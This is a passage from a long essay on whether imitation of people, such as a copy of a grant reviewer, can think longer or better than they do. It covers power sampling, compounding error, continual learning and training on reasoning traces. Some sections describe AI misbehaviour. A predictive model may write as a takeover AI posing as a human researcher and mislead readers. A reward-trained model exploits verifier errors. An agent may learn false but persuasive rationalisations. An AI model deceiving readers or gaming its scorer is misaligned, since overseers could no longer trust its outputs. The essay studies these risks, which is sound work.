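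Talwar and colleagues argue that none of the fast methods samples from the sharpened distribution. In one run with 64 candidates, all the final texts descended from only six openings. To see how the sharpened distribution itself would perform, they trained models to match it directly. This gave the best results of any method on one instruction-tuned Qwen model, but on Phi-3.5-mini it did worse than the population method on MATH500. It failed on the Qwen base model. A short text has fewer chances to lose probability than a long one, so the model collapsed into answers that were too short. A perfectly sharpened copy of a reviewer might likewise write a very brief review.

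In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Karan and Du's method on three newer base models and compared each with a reward-trained version. The table gives the percentage accuracy on MATH500 for some of these tests.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature or greedy | Power sampling | Reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
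| Talwar and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0 | 63.1 | 70.6 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 59.3 |

Zhang and colleagues ran their ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature, which brings it closer to greedy decoding, where the model always takes the likeliest next word. This helps to explain why their gains look so much smaller. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12 to 22 per cent.

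Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write, but replaced its word with the reward-trained model's wherever the two models' most probable next words differed. This changed about 4 per cent of the words and recovered 90 per cent of the gain from reward training on 120 AIME problems. When they instead inserted the base model's most probable word at such points, after the same opening word, accuracy reached only 14.7 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent. So reward training not only strengthened the model's existing preferences but also, at a few points, changed which word was most probable. A copy of a person, left to sharpen itself, would not make those choices.

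Sharpening and voting can also work against each other, as in the example of the four chains. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, sampled eight answers per problem and weighted the votes as power sampling would. This scored lower than an equal vote in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 34.1 to 15.7 per cent, below the 21.5 per cent of a single sample. In one setting they examined closely, the correct answers gained probability on average, but the strongest wrong answer gained more. Their fix, which ranks the answers by probability and limits the bonus for the top ones, removed the large losses but beat an equal vote in only five of the nine combinations.

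Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, instead add up the probabilities of all the chains that reach an answer before applying the exponent. In the reviewer example, this makes approval the most probable answer again. This method seems better for judgement, since a conclusion reached by several lines of thought has more support than one that rests on a single popular argument. But it can't correct a copy whose most probable answer is wrong. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) makes this point about any method that only concentrates a model on its existing answers. It also reports that training a model on its own consensus raised majority-vote accuracy by 2.4 to 3.3 points on four hard benchmarks, so learning without an answer key can sometimes do more than sharpen the model's existing preferences.

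### How errors add up along a chain

Making a single chain longer carries a different risk. Suppose that at each step the copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of writing something that no person would write there. The chance that a chain of 2,000 steps contains at least one such departure is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. One departure may do no harm. But the copy learned from text that people wrote, so after a departure it has to continue from text unlike its training data, and it may be more likely to go wrong again.

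*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) reviews the classical bound for this problem, which Ross and Bagnell derived in 2010. If the copy errs at a rate ε in the situations the person would meet, it makes at most T²ε errors over T steps. The bound grows with the square of T because an error can happen at any step and may spoil all the steps after it. If ε is 0.001, the bound is 10 errors for 100 steps and 4,000 errors for 2,000 steps. The second bound guarantees nothing, because it exceeds the number of steps.

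Ross and Bagnell also showed that a different training method lowers the bound to Tε, or two errors in 2,000 steps, when it is possible to recover from a mistake. Recovery is often possible in reasoning, since a reviewer can notice a mistake and go back. But finished reviews seldom show these corrections, so a model trained only on them has few examples of recovery to learn from.

The classical bound takes ε as given, however long the text is. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Foster, Block and Misra, shows that training with the logarithmic loss can avoid the growth with length. Because this loss adds up over all the tokens in a text, a copy that departs from the person 0.1 per cent of the time pays for it at each of the 2,000 steps, and with enough texts, training will prefer a better candidate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy π̂ and the person's true policy π* satisfy

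$$D_H^2\left(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\right)\le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here n is the number of training texts, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and D_H is the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions over whole texts are. The length of the texts doesn't appear on the right-hand side.

Suppose that log(|Π|/δ) is 100 and there are 20,000 texts, so the right-hand side is 0.01. If the person always does the same thing in the same situation, the copy departs from them in at most 1 per cent of the texts it produces. If the person's behaviour varies, the guarantee is weaker, and the copy's probability of any given outcome can differ from the person's by up to 10 percentage points, the square root of 0.01.

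The bound requires the person's true policy to be among the candidates, which is doubtful for any real network. The number of candidates must also not grow too fast with length. Most importantly for extended reasoning, the bound compares the copy with the person only on texts like those in the training data. If people wrote two pages and the developer makes the copy write twenty, the theorem does not cover the other eighteen. Some experiments find that accuracy falls as chains of reasoning get longer, though compounding error is only one possible cause.

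Cohen and colleagues develop the idea of a copy that asks the person when it is unsure. Their copy takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it, and asks the person for help the rest of the time. If one model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the person rejecting a proposal and another assigns 0.5, the copy rejects it with probability 0.5, approves it with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. In a small simulation with about half a million candidate models, the copy asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. This method keeps the copy close to the person without restarting the task after each mistake, but it checks only how well the copy matches the person, who may be as hasty as ever.

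### Copying solutions or learning from marks

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a base model to use up to H tokens on a problem. A verifier-free method trains the model to imitate n correct solutions from an expert, which may be a person, a search program or a larger model. A verifier-based method instead uses n attempts by the base model, each marked to show whether and where it reached the right answer.

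The reward is 0 for every token until the solution is correct, and 1 for every token after that. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a model that finds the answer at token 400 gets a total reward of about 600, one that finds it at token 900 gets about 100, and one that never finds it gets 0. The total therefore depends on how early the model finds the answer as well as whether it finds it.

The comparison depends on how much the base model's attempts vary. Setlur and colleagues call a model heterogeneous if its choices of next token make a large difference to its expected reward when the differences are added up over the whole solution. One attempt may go straight to the answer while another tries several failed ideas first. An expert close to the base model will vary similarly. To imitate such an expert, a learner has to reproduce its whole mix of solutions, and n solutions aren't enough to show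 which of many similar experts wrote them. When heterogeneity is high, every verifier-free method can fall short of the expert by on the order of H/√n in the worst case.

A verifier-based method can benefit from the variation if some attempts are clearly better than average. Under this condition, which Setlur and colleagues call anti-concentration, the base model has at least a constant probability c of beating its own average reward by a set margin on every problem. The margin grows with the base model's heterogeneity and with how far the expert may depart from the base model. Their method finds all the scoring rules that fit the marks well, then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of those rules. Its shortfall is at most on the order of H/(cn).

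If the amount of data n grows in proportion to the budget H, the shortfall from imitation grows like √H, while the shortfall from learning with marks stays roughly constant. The gap therefore also grows like √H, so quadrupling both the budget and the data doubles it. But the maximum reward is about H, so the gap is a shrinking share of the maximum. At H = 10,000, ignoring constants, it would be 100 out of 10,000. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that one method will solve an ever larger share of problems than the other. Setlur and colleagues argue separately that with large budgets the best expert can keep improving only by solving new problems, and they measure accuracy directly in their experiments.

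The theorem also assumes that the marks are accurate, that the true reward belongs to a known class of possible rewards, and that the expert is not too different from the base model. It concerns the worst case for imitation, so a particular expert may be much easier to copy. It measures only competence, not how faithfully a model copies a slow reviewer.

### The experiments behind the theorem

In the simplest experiment, GPT-2 XL, a small model, was given five numbers and had to write five others by following a hidden rule (double each number and add five). It could make as many attempts as its budget allowed. With a fixed amount of data, the model trained to imitate an expert fell further behind that expert as the budget grew, while the model trained by reinforcement learning with a trained verifier stayed close to the expert up to much larger budgets. At the largest budgets, the verifier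 became less accurate and the reinforcement-learning model also got worse, probably because it had learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes. When Setlur and colleagues made the base model less heterogeneous, imitation did better than reinforcement learning.

They then tested Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. The imitation method trained on stitched solutions, which put one or more wrong attempts before a right one. For example, if a farmer has 15 cows and three times as many chickens, the solution first answers 30 chickens, then starts again and answers 45. The verifier-based method, Best-of-N, generated several answers and used a model trained on marked answers to select the best one. It matched imitation with about an eighth of the test-time compute, or a sixth of the training data. For the smaller model, the gap in accuracy widened from 9 to 20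 per cent as test-time compute and training data increased together.

The largest comparison used s1, the 32-billion-parameter model whose competition scores rose when its developers forced it to reason for longer. It was trained to imitate reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models and received no marks for its answers. At equal compute, writing many short answers and selecting one with a trained verifier did better than making s1 think longer. The short answers were 512 tokens long on MATH500 and 1,024 on AIME.

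These results fit the theory, but the methods compared differ in more than the use of a verifier. The imitating models revise a single line of reasoning, while the verifier-based method, best-of-N, picks from many separate attempts, which may explain some of its advantage. Comparing the verifier's choice with a simple vote on the same attempts would show how much the verifier's scores add. The clearest support for the theory comes from sorting problems by heterogeneity. Best-of-N was 2.1 points worse than imitation where heterogeneity was low, 2.6 points better where it was medium, and 4.7 points better where it was high.

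Karan and Du's results are compatible with the theorem, even though their method, power sampling, uses no marks and sometimes matches reinforcement learning. The theorem compares ways of training on new data, while power sampling makes better use of abilities the base model already has. Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest that these abilities are not enough on harder problems, where reward training still helps.

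### Where a judgement would get its marks

In chess or Go the rules determine who won, so a program can learn to estimate its chances of winning from a position and use that estimate to guide its search. A copy of a reviewer could likewise use a statistical check or a literature search to correct itself. But no calculation shows how much the local scope of the Barcelona proposal should have counted against it.

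The obvious substitute is a scorer trained on reviewers' past scores. More computation then finds the reasoning that this scorer rates highest, but those scores reflect the reviewers' haste. Searching harder may only find more persuasive ways to reach a hasty verdict, or exploit the scorer's errors, as the reward-trained model probably did in the number experiment. Power sampling with an added reward has the same limit. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) points out that it works only for tasks with a reliable verifier.

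A developer could instead pay some reviewers to spend a week on each proposal in a sample, and use their final verdicts as the marks. These marks would represent the judgement the developer wants, at least for those reviewers and that kind of reflection. They would also be noisy and expensive, and two careful reviewers could disagree without either mark being wrong.

The reviewers could also write down how they reached their verdicts, so that the copy could imitate their deliberation. Setlur and colleagues' results suggest that this would work best if the reviewers deliberated in similar ways, for instance by considering the same questions in the same order. But a common order would favour one way of reflecting over others.

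## Whether a copy can think for weeks as a person does

A reviewer who spends a week on a proposal learns as they work, and by Friday may see a flaw in the method that they lacked the background to see on Monday. When a copy writes for the equivalent of a week, its weights (the numbers in a network that training adjusts) don't change, and it gains only more text to read back. In March 2026, Steven Byrnes argued that this difference prevents an imitation from reproducing long human thought, writing that "you can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn".

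### Changing the notes or changing the thinker

Byrnes's main examples of continual learning are the human brain and two game-playing programs, an Atari player from 2013 and AlphaZero from 2017. Each program has one rule for choosing its next action and another that permanently changes its weights so that later actions are better. Both start from random weights with no expert to copy, and improve the longer they run. By continual learning, Byrnes means acquiring new ways of thinking. He complains that people who discuss language models often treat it as a problem of losing track of information, which longer contexts or better notes might solve. He argues that no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old grows into a 35-year-old expert.

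Suppose a developer trains a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the Atari player's moves as the player learns the game Breakout over a million steps. The developer then fixes the transformer's weights and lets it play on. It may copy the player well at any stage covered in training, but Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep improving as the player would. The player improves by changing its weights, and the transformer would have to work out the effects of millions of such changes while its own weights stayed the same.

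Byrnes accepts that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this by searching all possible programs until it found the player's learning algorithm. Training a transformer finds only the fixed network that comes closest to the player's behaviour. Even ambitious searches for new learning algorithms cover only about 100 bits of choices, far fewer than it takes to write one down. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm would know after millions of steps is to run it, which is no longer imitation.

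Byrnes applies this to a typical person, Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of introductory category theory, because many people who know the subject have written about it. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the month of learning itself, at least in a way that would carry over to Joe spending years on a field that doesn't exist yet. He makes an exception for very short periods, because people can't learn much in a minute either. A reviewer's afternoon with a proposal is close to this exception, much closer than a month of retraining in a new specialism.

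### A model that has never met linear algebra

Suppose a developer removes all linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training data, then puts linear algebra textbooks into the model's context, which is the text it can read while answering. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail on questions that the books don't directly answer, however long it reasoned.

His reason is that a transformer produces each word by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers, each building on the results of the one below. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. Byrnes argues that the model would have to work through all of these concepts in one pass through its layers before it could write a useful word, and then do it all again for the next word. Its own notes wouldn't help, because they are more text that it can't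 follow, and neither would the working notes of Arthur Cayley, one of the inventors of the matrix.

A student with the same books can make progress because she changes as she reads. After a few weeks, a sentence that once meant nothing to her makes sense, and she can use it to understand the next one. If she could send her notes back to the start of the course, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the subject.

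Commenters on Byrnes's post disputed the claim that the model starts again with each word. A result in the top layers can't pass directly to the lower ones, but the model can write it down, and the lower layers then read it on the next pass. With L layers and T written words, the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows from about L to about T × L, which is 500,000 steps for 50 layers and 10,000 words. However, each written word carries much less information than the layers computed.

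A second reply is that stored context can substitute for changed weights. As a transformer reads, it stores intermediate results for each word and uses them to process later words. If the model has written a clear explanation of what a matrix is, the results stored at the end of that explanation could guide its processing of later words much as a change in the weights would. Another commenter pointed out that the results stored in low layers have had little processing, and that the model can use the richer results from high layers only in the high layers of later words.

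The model can use written steps to check whether the vector (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It can write that 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, then that 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and then that (3, 3) is three times (1, 1), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. Each line needs only arithmetic and one rule from the textbook. It is harder to see how written steps would lead the model to think of eigenvectors in a problem where nobody has mentioned a matrix, and Byrnes's test requires that kind of understanding.

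Byrnes answered that the textbooks and the model's notes together are just a longer textbook, which the model still has to understand in a single pass. He claimed that no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that has never seen linear algebra. His main critic agreed this would settle the question if it were true, but thought such a text might exist for a larger model in the near future. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations that suit its own lower layers, to try several, and to notice when one isn't working.

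The same critic doubted that ordinary training on text would produce this skill. If the skill had to be trained by rewarding success instead, those rewards would shape how the copy learns, rather than the person's example. The copy might then come to understand linear algebra but respond to it quite differently from the person.

The critic also argued that much useful work needs few new concepts. Statistics, computer science and machine learning already have well-developed ideas, so a model could do a great deal of AI research without inventing a field as deep as linear algebra. Byrnes similarly thinks that someone who had read two billion lines of code could finish an eight-hour programming task in an unfamiliar program without learning anything new. Most grant proposals also use concepts that already appear in a model's training data, so a copy of a reviewer might reach a well-informed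 verdict without learning as a person does. But this reply is about competence, and doesn't help a developer who wants to know what this reviewer would think after a month in the specialism, since that depends on how the month would change them.

The dispute is unresolved. The critic accepts that current models learn poorly in this way and would fail the linear algebra test. Byrnes accepts that a network with an enormous internal memory, updated at every step, could in principle imitate another learning algorithm, but he is confident that training would never find such a network in practice. Another commenter saw the argument as an objection to transformers rather than to imitation, because a different design could pass results from high layers straight back to low ones. The central disagreement is over how much new understanding a model can take from a text in a single pass, and nobody has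 measured this for a whole unfamiliar field.

### Imitating the learning itself

Byrnes had already argued about this with Cole Wyeth, who proposes a scheme called Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation. In it, a person (the principal) consults an AI advisor slightly smarter than they are, under rules designed to keep its advice from harming them on average. A developer records what the pair does and trains an imitation of it. The imitation then becomes the principal and consults a smarter advisor, and the process repeats.

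Wyeth illustrates the rules with a gamble. The principal can take $6, or draw one of ten coded numbers and win $10 if a particular digit of the decoded number is 1. Each number has an even chance of winning. The advisor can break codes. If it shows that seven of the ten numbers win, the gamble is worth at least $7 and the principal should accept. If it shows only five winners, it may be hiding five losers, and the gamble may be worth only $5. But if the principal knows that the advisor couldn't have broken the other five codes, its silence about them isn't evidence that they lose, and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = $7.50. Wyeth later came to doubt that the scheme would work with a language model as the advisor. Training may already have done a vast amount of calculation for the model, so it is hard to know what it couldn't have worked out.

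Byrnes objected to the imitation step. He argued that a person keeps learning but an imitation captures only a snapshot of them, so the first imitation would lose more ability than the advisor had added. Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human must learn too.

Byrnes answered that the same could be said of AlphaZero, and proposed a test. A developer trains AlphaZero at chess until it reaches a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. A transformer then trains on the record of AlphaZero's progress from 0 to 2500. With its weights fixed and no practice games, the transformer must then improve to 3500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 3500 should take about 99.7 per cent of the points from one rated 2500, so the transformer would have to discover a great deal about chess that was not in the record.

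Wyeth at first called the claim that this would work "certainly false", then explained that a future imitation learner could do it if it had the same chess simulator as AlphaZero and played about as many games. Another commenter sketched a version for Go. A language model with a context of 200,000 tokens could write out about 200 positions, enough to consider the 14 best moves and the 14 best replies to each. It would use them to improve its estimate of the first position, then update its weights to predict the improved estimate. Byrnes didn't dispute the sketch. He argued that something has to update the weights, and here the model's own search does so instead of a teacher's example.

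If a developer adds such a learning rule to an imitation, the safety case that Cohen and Hutter make for imitation no longer covers the result. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man program that first copies players who are kind to the ghosts and then trains to raise its score. It would soon stop being kind to them. Wyeth replied that he wanted to improve the imitation so that it changes over time as people do, not to add a second objective.

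When Byrnes and Wyeth returned to the subject in 2026, they agreed that this would require a family of learning algorithms that includes human learning. The developer would use data from a person to pick out the algorithm that matches them. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle, but asked why Wyeth would still need advisors if he could run a million copies of the person at 100 times normal speed. Wyeth answered that it may be hard to copy someone faithfully for 1,000 years. No human has lived that long, so it isn't clear what a correct copy would do.

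Wyeth's version keeps the safety argument only if the data show how the person learns as well as what they think. Most records of reviewers contain only finished opinions. Two reviewers might write much the same in January but respond so differently to new evidence that they disagree by March. The January reviews wouldn't be enough to train a copy to learn like one reviewer rather than the other. The developer would have to choose a learning rule, and the copy's March verdict would partly reflect that choice.

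### Predicting a researcher or predicting a text

Even a copy that could learn might be predicting the wrong thing. The alignment researcher John Wentworth distinguishes simulating researchers from predicting what they will publish. A simulation would run the researchers' minds for a long time in a stable environment where they could work. A prediction might come from prompting a language model for a post by Wentworth from 2050.

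Wentworth sees two ways that prompting a model for a post he would write in 2050 could go wrong. If the model sticks closely to its training data, it will produce more of what he has already written. If it predicts the future well, it may predict that a powerful AI will have taken over before 2050, and write what that AI would write while pretending to be Wentworth. Prompting for next year's post is safer but less useful. A simulation avoids the takeover problem because its researchers live in a world where no AI takes over. A prompt can't create that world, because it only provides evidence that a certain text exists, and the model infers what kind of world would contain it.

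Wentworth concludes that imitation can improve humanity's chances only by a limited amount. If the model assigns a one-in-32 chance to humanity avoiding a takeover, the developer has to steer it towards an outcome that is unlikely but fairly ordinary. If the chance is one in a million, most of the futures without a takeover may contain something stranger, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, and few may contain researchers calmly working. He still regards imitating researchers as the best of the simple alignment ideas.

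One reply to Wentworth is that the imagined researcher need not move into the future. They could wake up on the same date repeatedly, with a written record of their earlier work but no memory of it, and the developer could check some of the predictions with the real researcher. This greatly reduces the danger of a future AI author, but it brings back Byrnes's problem, because a researcher who loses their memory every night and restarts from notes is in much the same position as the model with the textbooks.

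Another commenter pointed out that an unlikely world need not be hard to predict. A developer could describe many ordinary events, such as weather on election days that helps politicians who favour strict AI laws. Together these would make a takeover less likely without requiring the model to predict anything unusual. But the commenter warned that the model might infer from such a convenient pattern that an AI was controlling the weather.

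*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the world that produces its text. On this view, Wentworth's two options differ less than they seem to. If the prompt shows a researcher starting a project and asks for the result a year later, a good predictor has to model the researcher's work during that year. But the model may also predict text by someone other than the researcher. If a developer asks for work better than any human could produce, the most likely author is an AI, and the model will predict what that AI would write, including anything meant to mislead its readers.

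This can happen quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before reading the request, the model gives a 99.9 per cent chance that a person wrote the document and a 0.1 per cent chance that an AI did. If one person in ten and one AI in two could write something as good as the developer wants, the chance of an AI author rises only to about 0.5 per cent. If one person in a million and one AI in a hundred could, it rises to about 91 per cent.

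The developer can't fix this by stating that a human wrote the document. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a prompt can only supply observations, and an AI could have written that statement too. They suggest choosing conditions that make a human author much more likely, and asking for only slightly more than people can do. Reliable information about where a text came from would help, though someone could fake that as well. An early date on the prompt is a weaker safeguard, because *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. A developer has to leave later text out of the training data to do that.

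The same problem can arise within a single chain of thought. Hubinger and colleagues argue that trusting a model's written reasoning requires believing that the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner at each step. A copy of a grant reviewer may start by predicting that reviewer, but if its notes become more thorough than anything the reviewer has written, it may by then be predicting someone else. Unlike errors that build up along the chain, this makes the copy less faithful even if every step is correct. Training on labelled records of one reviewer would reduce the problem, but only for reviews of ordinary length.

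### Experiments that bear on the question

Nobody had run the linear algebra test when Byrnes proposed it. The closest experiment so far uses a much smaller gap in a model's knowledge. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 on 10,000 sums with single-digit numbers, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. Zero appeared only as the last digit of longer answers, never as a number by itself. None of the models could then solve sums that contained zero, and neither could two larger models with a billion parameters.

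When Zeng and colleagues mixed 64 sums containing zero into the training data, a model that had also trained on ordinary English got more than 60 per cent of the test sums right. With 1,024 such sums, it got more than 90 per cent. Training on English, with numerals and mathematical symbols removed, roughly halved the number of examples needed. These results fit Byrnes's view that new concepts have to be learned by changing the weights. They don't test the replies to him, because the models had no textbook to read and could not reason in writing.

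Models trained only on old text allow a closer test of learning from context. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on English text from before 1931. They also trained a modern twin on web text, with the same design and amount of training computation, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. *Introducing talkie* describes a test in which pairs of old and modern models saw a few Python functions as examples and then had 100 attempts at each programming problem.

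In one success, an old-text model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. *Talkie*, an AI-generated summary of the project, reports that the old-text models did far worse than their modern twins but improved steadily with size. Models can therefore learn some things from context in a field that their training data leave out. But the decoding function needed only one small change to the example, while Byrnes's test requires many concepts that depend on one another. That test wouldn't work on the old-text models either, since mathematicians were writing about matrices well before 1931.

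*CL-bench* (2026) tests models on unfamiliar material that experts wrote or took from obscure sources. GPT-5.1, the best performer at the time, solved only 0.9 per cent of 1,000 tasks when the researchers removed this material, so almost everything it solved with the material depended on reading it. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that the full benchmark has 1,899 tasks, with about 10,400 tokens of material on average and 65,000 at most, and that twelve methods for learning from context did little better than giving the model all the material. The benchmark shows that models can use new knowledge without changing their weights, but even its longest material is much shorter than a shelf of textbooks.

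*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares written notes with weight changes. A small language model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, and then biology questions. One method that only rewrote the model's instructions raised its financial score by almost 40 per cent, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. The only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels changed the weights while keeping the model close to its earlier version. On tasks in a web application, however, a written playbook and weight changes both helped the model build on experience. The model ran with its reasoning mode off, so the comparison provides little evidence about long chains of thought.

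A fair version of the linear algebra test would compare a model that reasons at length over the textbooks with an identical model that also trains on them. It would need to test both a plain imitation and a model trained with reinforcement learning, because the most hopeful reply to Byrnes relies on that training. If the plain imitation could solve new problems without training on the textbooks, Byrnes would be wrong about the case he chose. If only the reinforcement-trained model could, his conclusion about imitation would still hold, but his wider doubts about models with fixed weights would not.

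Byrnes also suggested an easier way to test whether an imitation can pick up a way of learning. A developer would record a game-playing program as it improves, stop well before the program reaches its best, train an imitation on the record, and see whether it beats every score there. A commenter had offered him a published experiment as a counterexample, but conceded that its graph didn't show the imitation doing better than anything it had watched. Another commenter trained a small network with an internal memory on 50-step records of a program learning which slot machines pay best, and the network kept learning successfully to step 100. This is an easy case, since such a program needs little more than a running count and average for each machine.

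These tests measure only competence. To test fidelity, a developer could follow a group of reviewers through a month of study in a new specialism, recording what they read and how they judged a set of proposals each week. A copy of each reviewer, trained only on the first week's record, would get the same reading and try to predict that reviewer's verdicts in the fourth week. It would have to predict them better than a copy that skipped the reading, and better than the average verdict of the other reviewers after the same study. Without the second comparison, the copy could pass by learning only what everyone learns from the specialism, and nothing about how this reviewer changes their mind.

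## Training on people's thoughts as well as their actions

Most records of reviewers contain only finished opinions, so a copy trained on them has almost no deliberation to imitate. A reviewer may have suspected a flaw in the statistics, reread the methods, dropped the suspicion and then settled on the local scope, but the record shows only the last step. If a developer asks the copy to reason for five pages before giving its opinion, it has to base those pages on other text in its training data, such as textbooks and forum arguments.

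### Asking for a reason with each move

Arbital's *Imitation and justification* contains an early proposal by Christiano for collecting the missing thoughts. In his example, a person playing the board game Go gives a reason for each move, for instance that a certain group of stones is dead (its owner can't save it). The model learns to predict the move and the reason together. When it plays, it produces both, and the program discards the reason.

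Training on players' reasons helps because some of what good players know never shows in their moves. In a Go ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every step. A stone further along the path, called a ladder breaker, lets the group escape. Strong players see the breaker and don't start the chase, so a model could be trained on many games that contain no ladders. A single comment about the stone would explain why the chase never happened.

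Christiano also considers training the model against an evaluator that tries to distinguish its output from a person's. If the model has to give reasons, the evaluator can penalise an elaborate move that serves none of the aims people would claim to have. In another version, one model (Alice) proposes and defends a move, and another (Bob) criticises the defence. Both learn to argue as people would in their place. In normal use the program stops as soon as Alice proposes a move, so Bob only serves to improve training.

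All of this assumes that people's stated reasons influenced their actions. Suppose a reviewer dislikes a method and rejects every proposal that uses it, but always writes that the sample is too small. A copy trained to write the reason and then the verdict learns that small samples lead to rejection. With more time to think, it checks the sample in the next such proposal, finds it large enough and recommends funding. The real reviewer would have raised another objection, so the copy has become less faithful. It may be closer to the reviewer's idealised judgement if the reviewer would be embarrassed to learn what drove their verdicts. But if the reviewer has a good objection to the method that they never wrote down, the copy is now further from that judgement.

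To benefit from more computation when it plays, the model also has to write the reason before the move. A reason written afterwards can help the model learn, but it can't change the move.

Christiano worries most that imitating a person may be harder than doing the task. He suggests that people might adjust their reasons to make them easier to learn. For example, a player who sees at a glance that a group is dead might spell out small steps for the model to follow. This could make the model a better player, but the steps would no longer record how the person chose the move.

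### Copying the thoughts of a program

*Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023), the first thorough test of the idea, avoided the problem of false reasons by using a program instead of people. Hu and Clune trained agents in BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it and follows instructions such as "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key". BabyAI comes with a hand-coded solver, and Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate its internal plans into short phrases. When the solver was opening a red door to look for something, the recorded thought was "open red door to explore". They produced a million episodes this way and added some random thoughts and actions as noise.

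The agent has two parts, one that writes a thought at each step and one that chooses an action after reading it. Training minimises

$$-\alpha\log\pi(\text{thought}\mid\text{mission, observations, earlier thoughts})-\log\pi(\text{action}\mid\text{mission, observations, thought})$$

with α = 2, so errors in the thoughts count twice as much as errors in the actions. The second term alone, without the thought, would be ordinary behavioural cloning.

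Thought Cloning solved 96.2 per cent of new environments, compared with 91.2 per cent for behavioural cloning. A larger behavioural-cloning network, with about as many parameters as Thought Cloning and given twice as many episodes, reached 92.7 per cent. The two-part network solved only 65.5 per cent when it was not trained on the thoughts, so the two-part design did not help by itself.

The advantage grew on tasks unlike those in training. The training tasks took 84 steps on average, and Hu and Clune tested the agents on some that took more than 425. When the agent acted on thoughts supplied by the solver, it succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest tasks, so its own thoughts were the weak point.

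An early version of the agent trained only on the solver's perfect thoughts. When it had a wrong thought, it could stick to it for thousands of steps, because its training data contained no examples of abandoning a bad plan. Hu and Clune solved this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training. For the same reason, records of human thinking would need to include false starts, which people tend to leave out when they explain themselves.

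The experiment shows that thoughts are worth copying when they are complete and determine the actions. The solver's plans meet both conditions by design. Human commentary may meet neither, and Hu and Clune warn that an agent could learn from it to give false but persuasive rationalisations. They hoped to use online videos of people talking while they play games, and expected to have to filter out remarks such as requests to subscribe. The agent in the experiment writes one thought per step, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when it thinks for longer than its teacher did.

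### Guessing the thoughts behind a text

Researchers can't ask most writers what they were thinking as they wrote, so some have a model guess. Training reinforces a guessed thought if it makes the person's next words more probable. Because the guesses are tested against the recorded text, this method can be used even when the text discusses a question with no right answer.

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, applied this to Mistral 7B, a base model, using web pages about mathematics. After every token on a page, the model writes several short thoughts. A small added network decides how far to trust the prediction made with a thought over the one made without it. Each thought then gets the reward

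$$r=\log p(\text{next words}\mid\text{text, thought})-\log \bar p(\text{next words}\mid\text{text})$$

where p̄ is the average over all the thoughts sampled at that point. Training makes the thoughts with positive rewards more probable. The reward covers several tokens ahead, so it depends less on the exact next word and more on the meaning of what follows.

On average, the thoughts hardly improved prediction. The gains came mostly on the tokens that were hardest to predict, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. When the model had to answer directly, its accuracy rose from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 36.3 to 47.2 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an ideal predictor of text would gain nothing from the thoughts, just as the perfect copy of a reviewer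 who jots down notes first would gain nothing from the notes.

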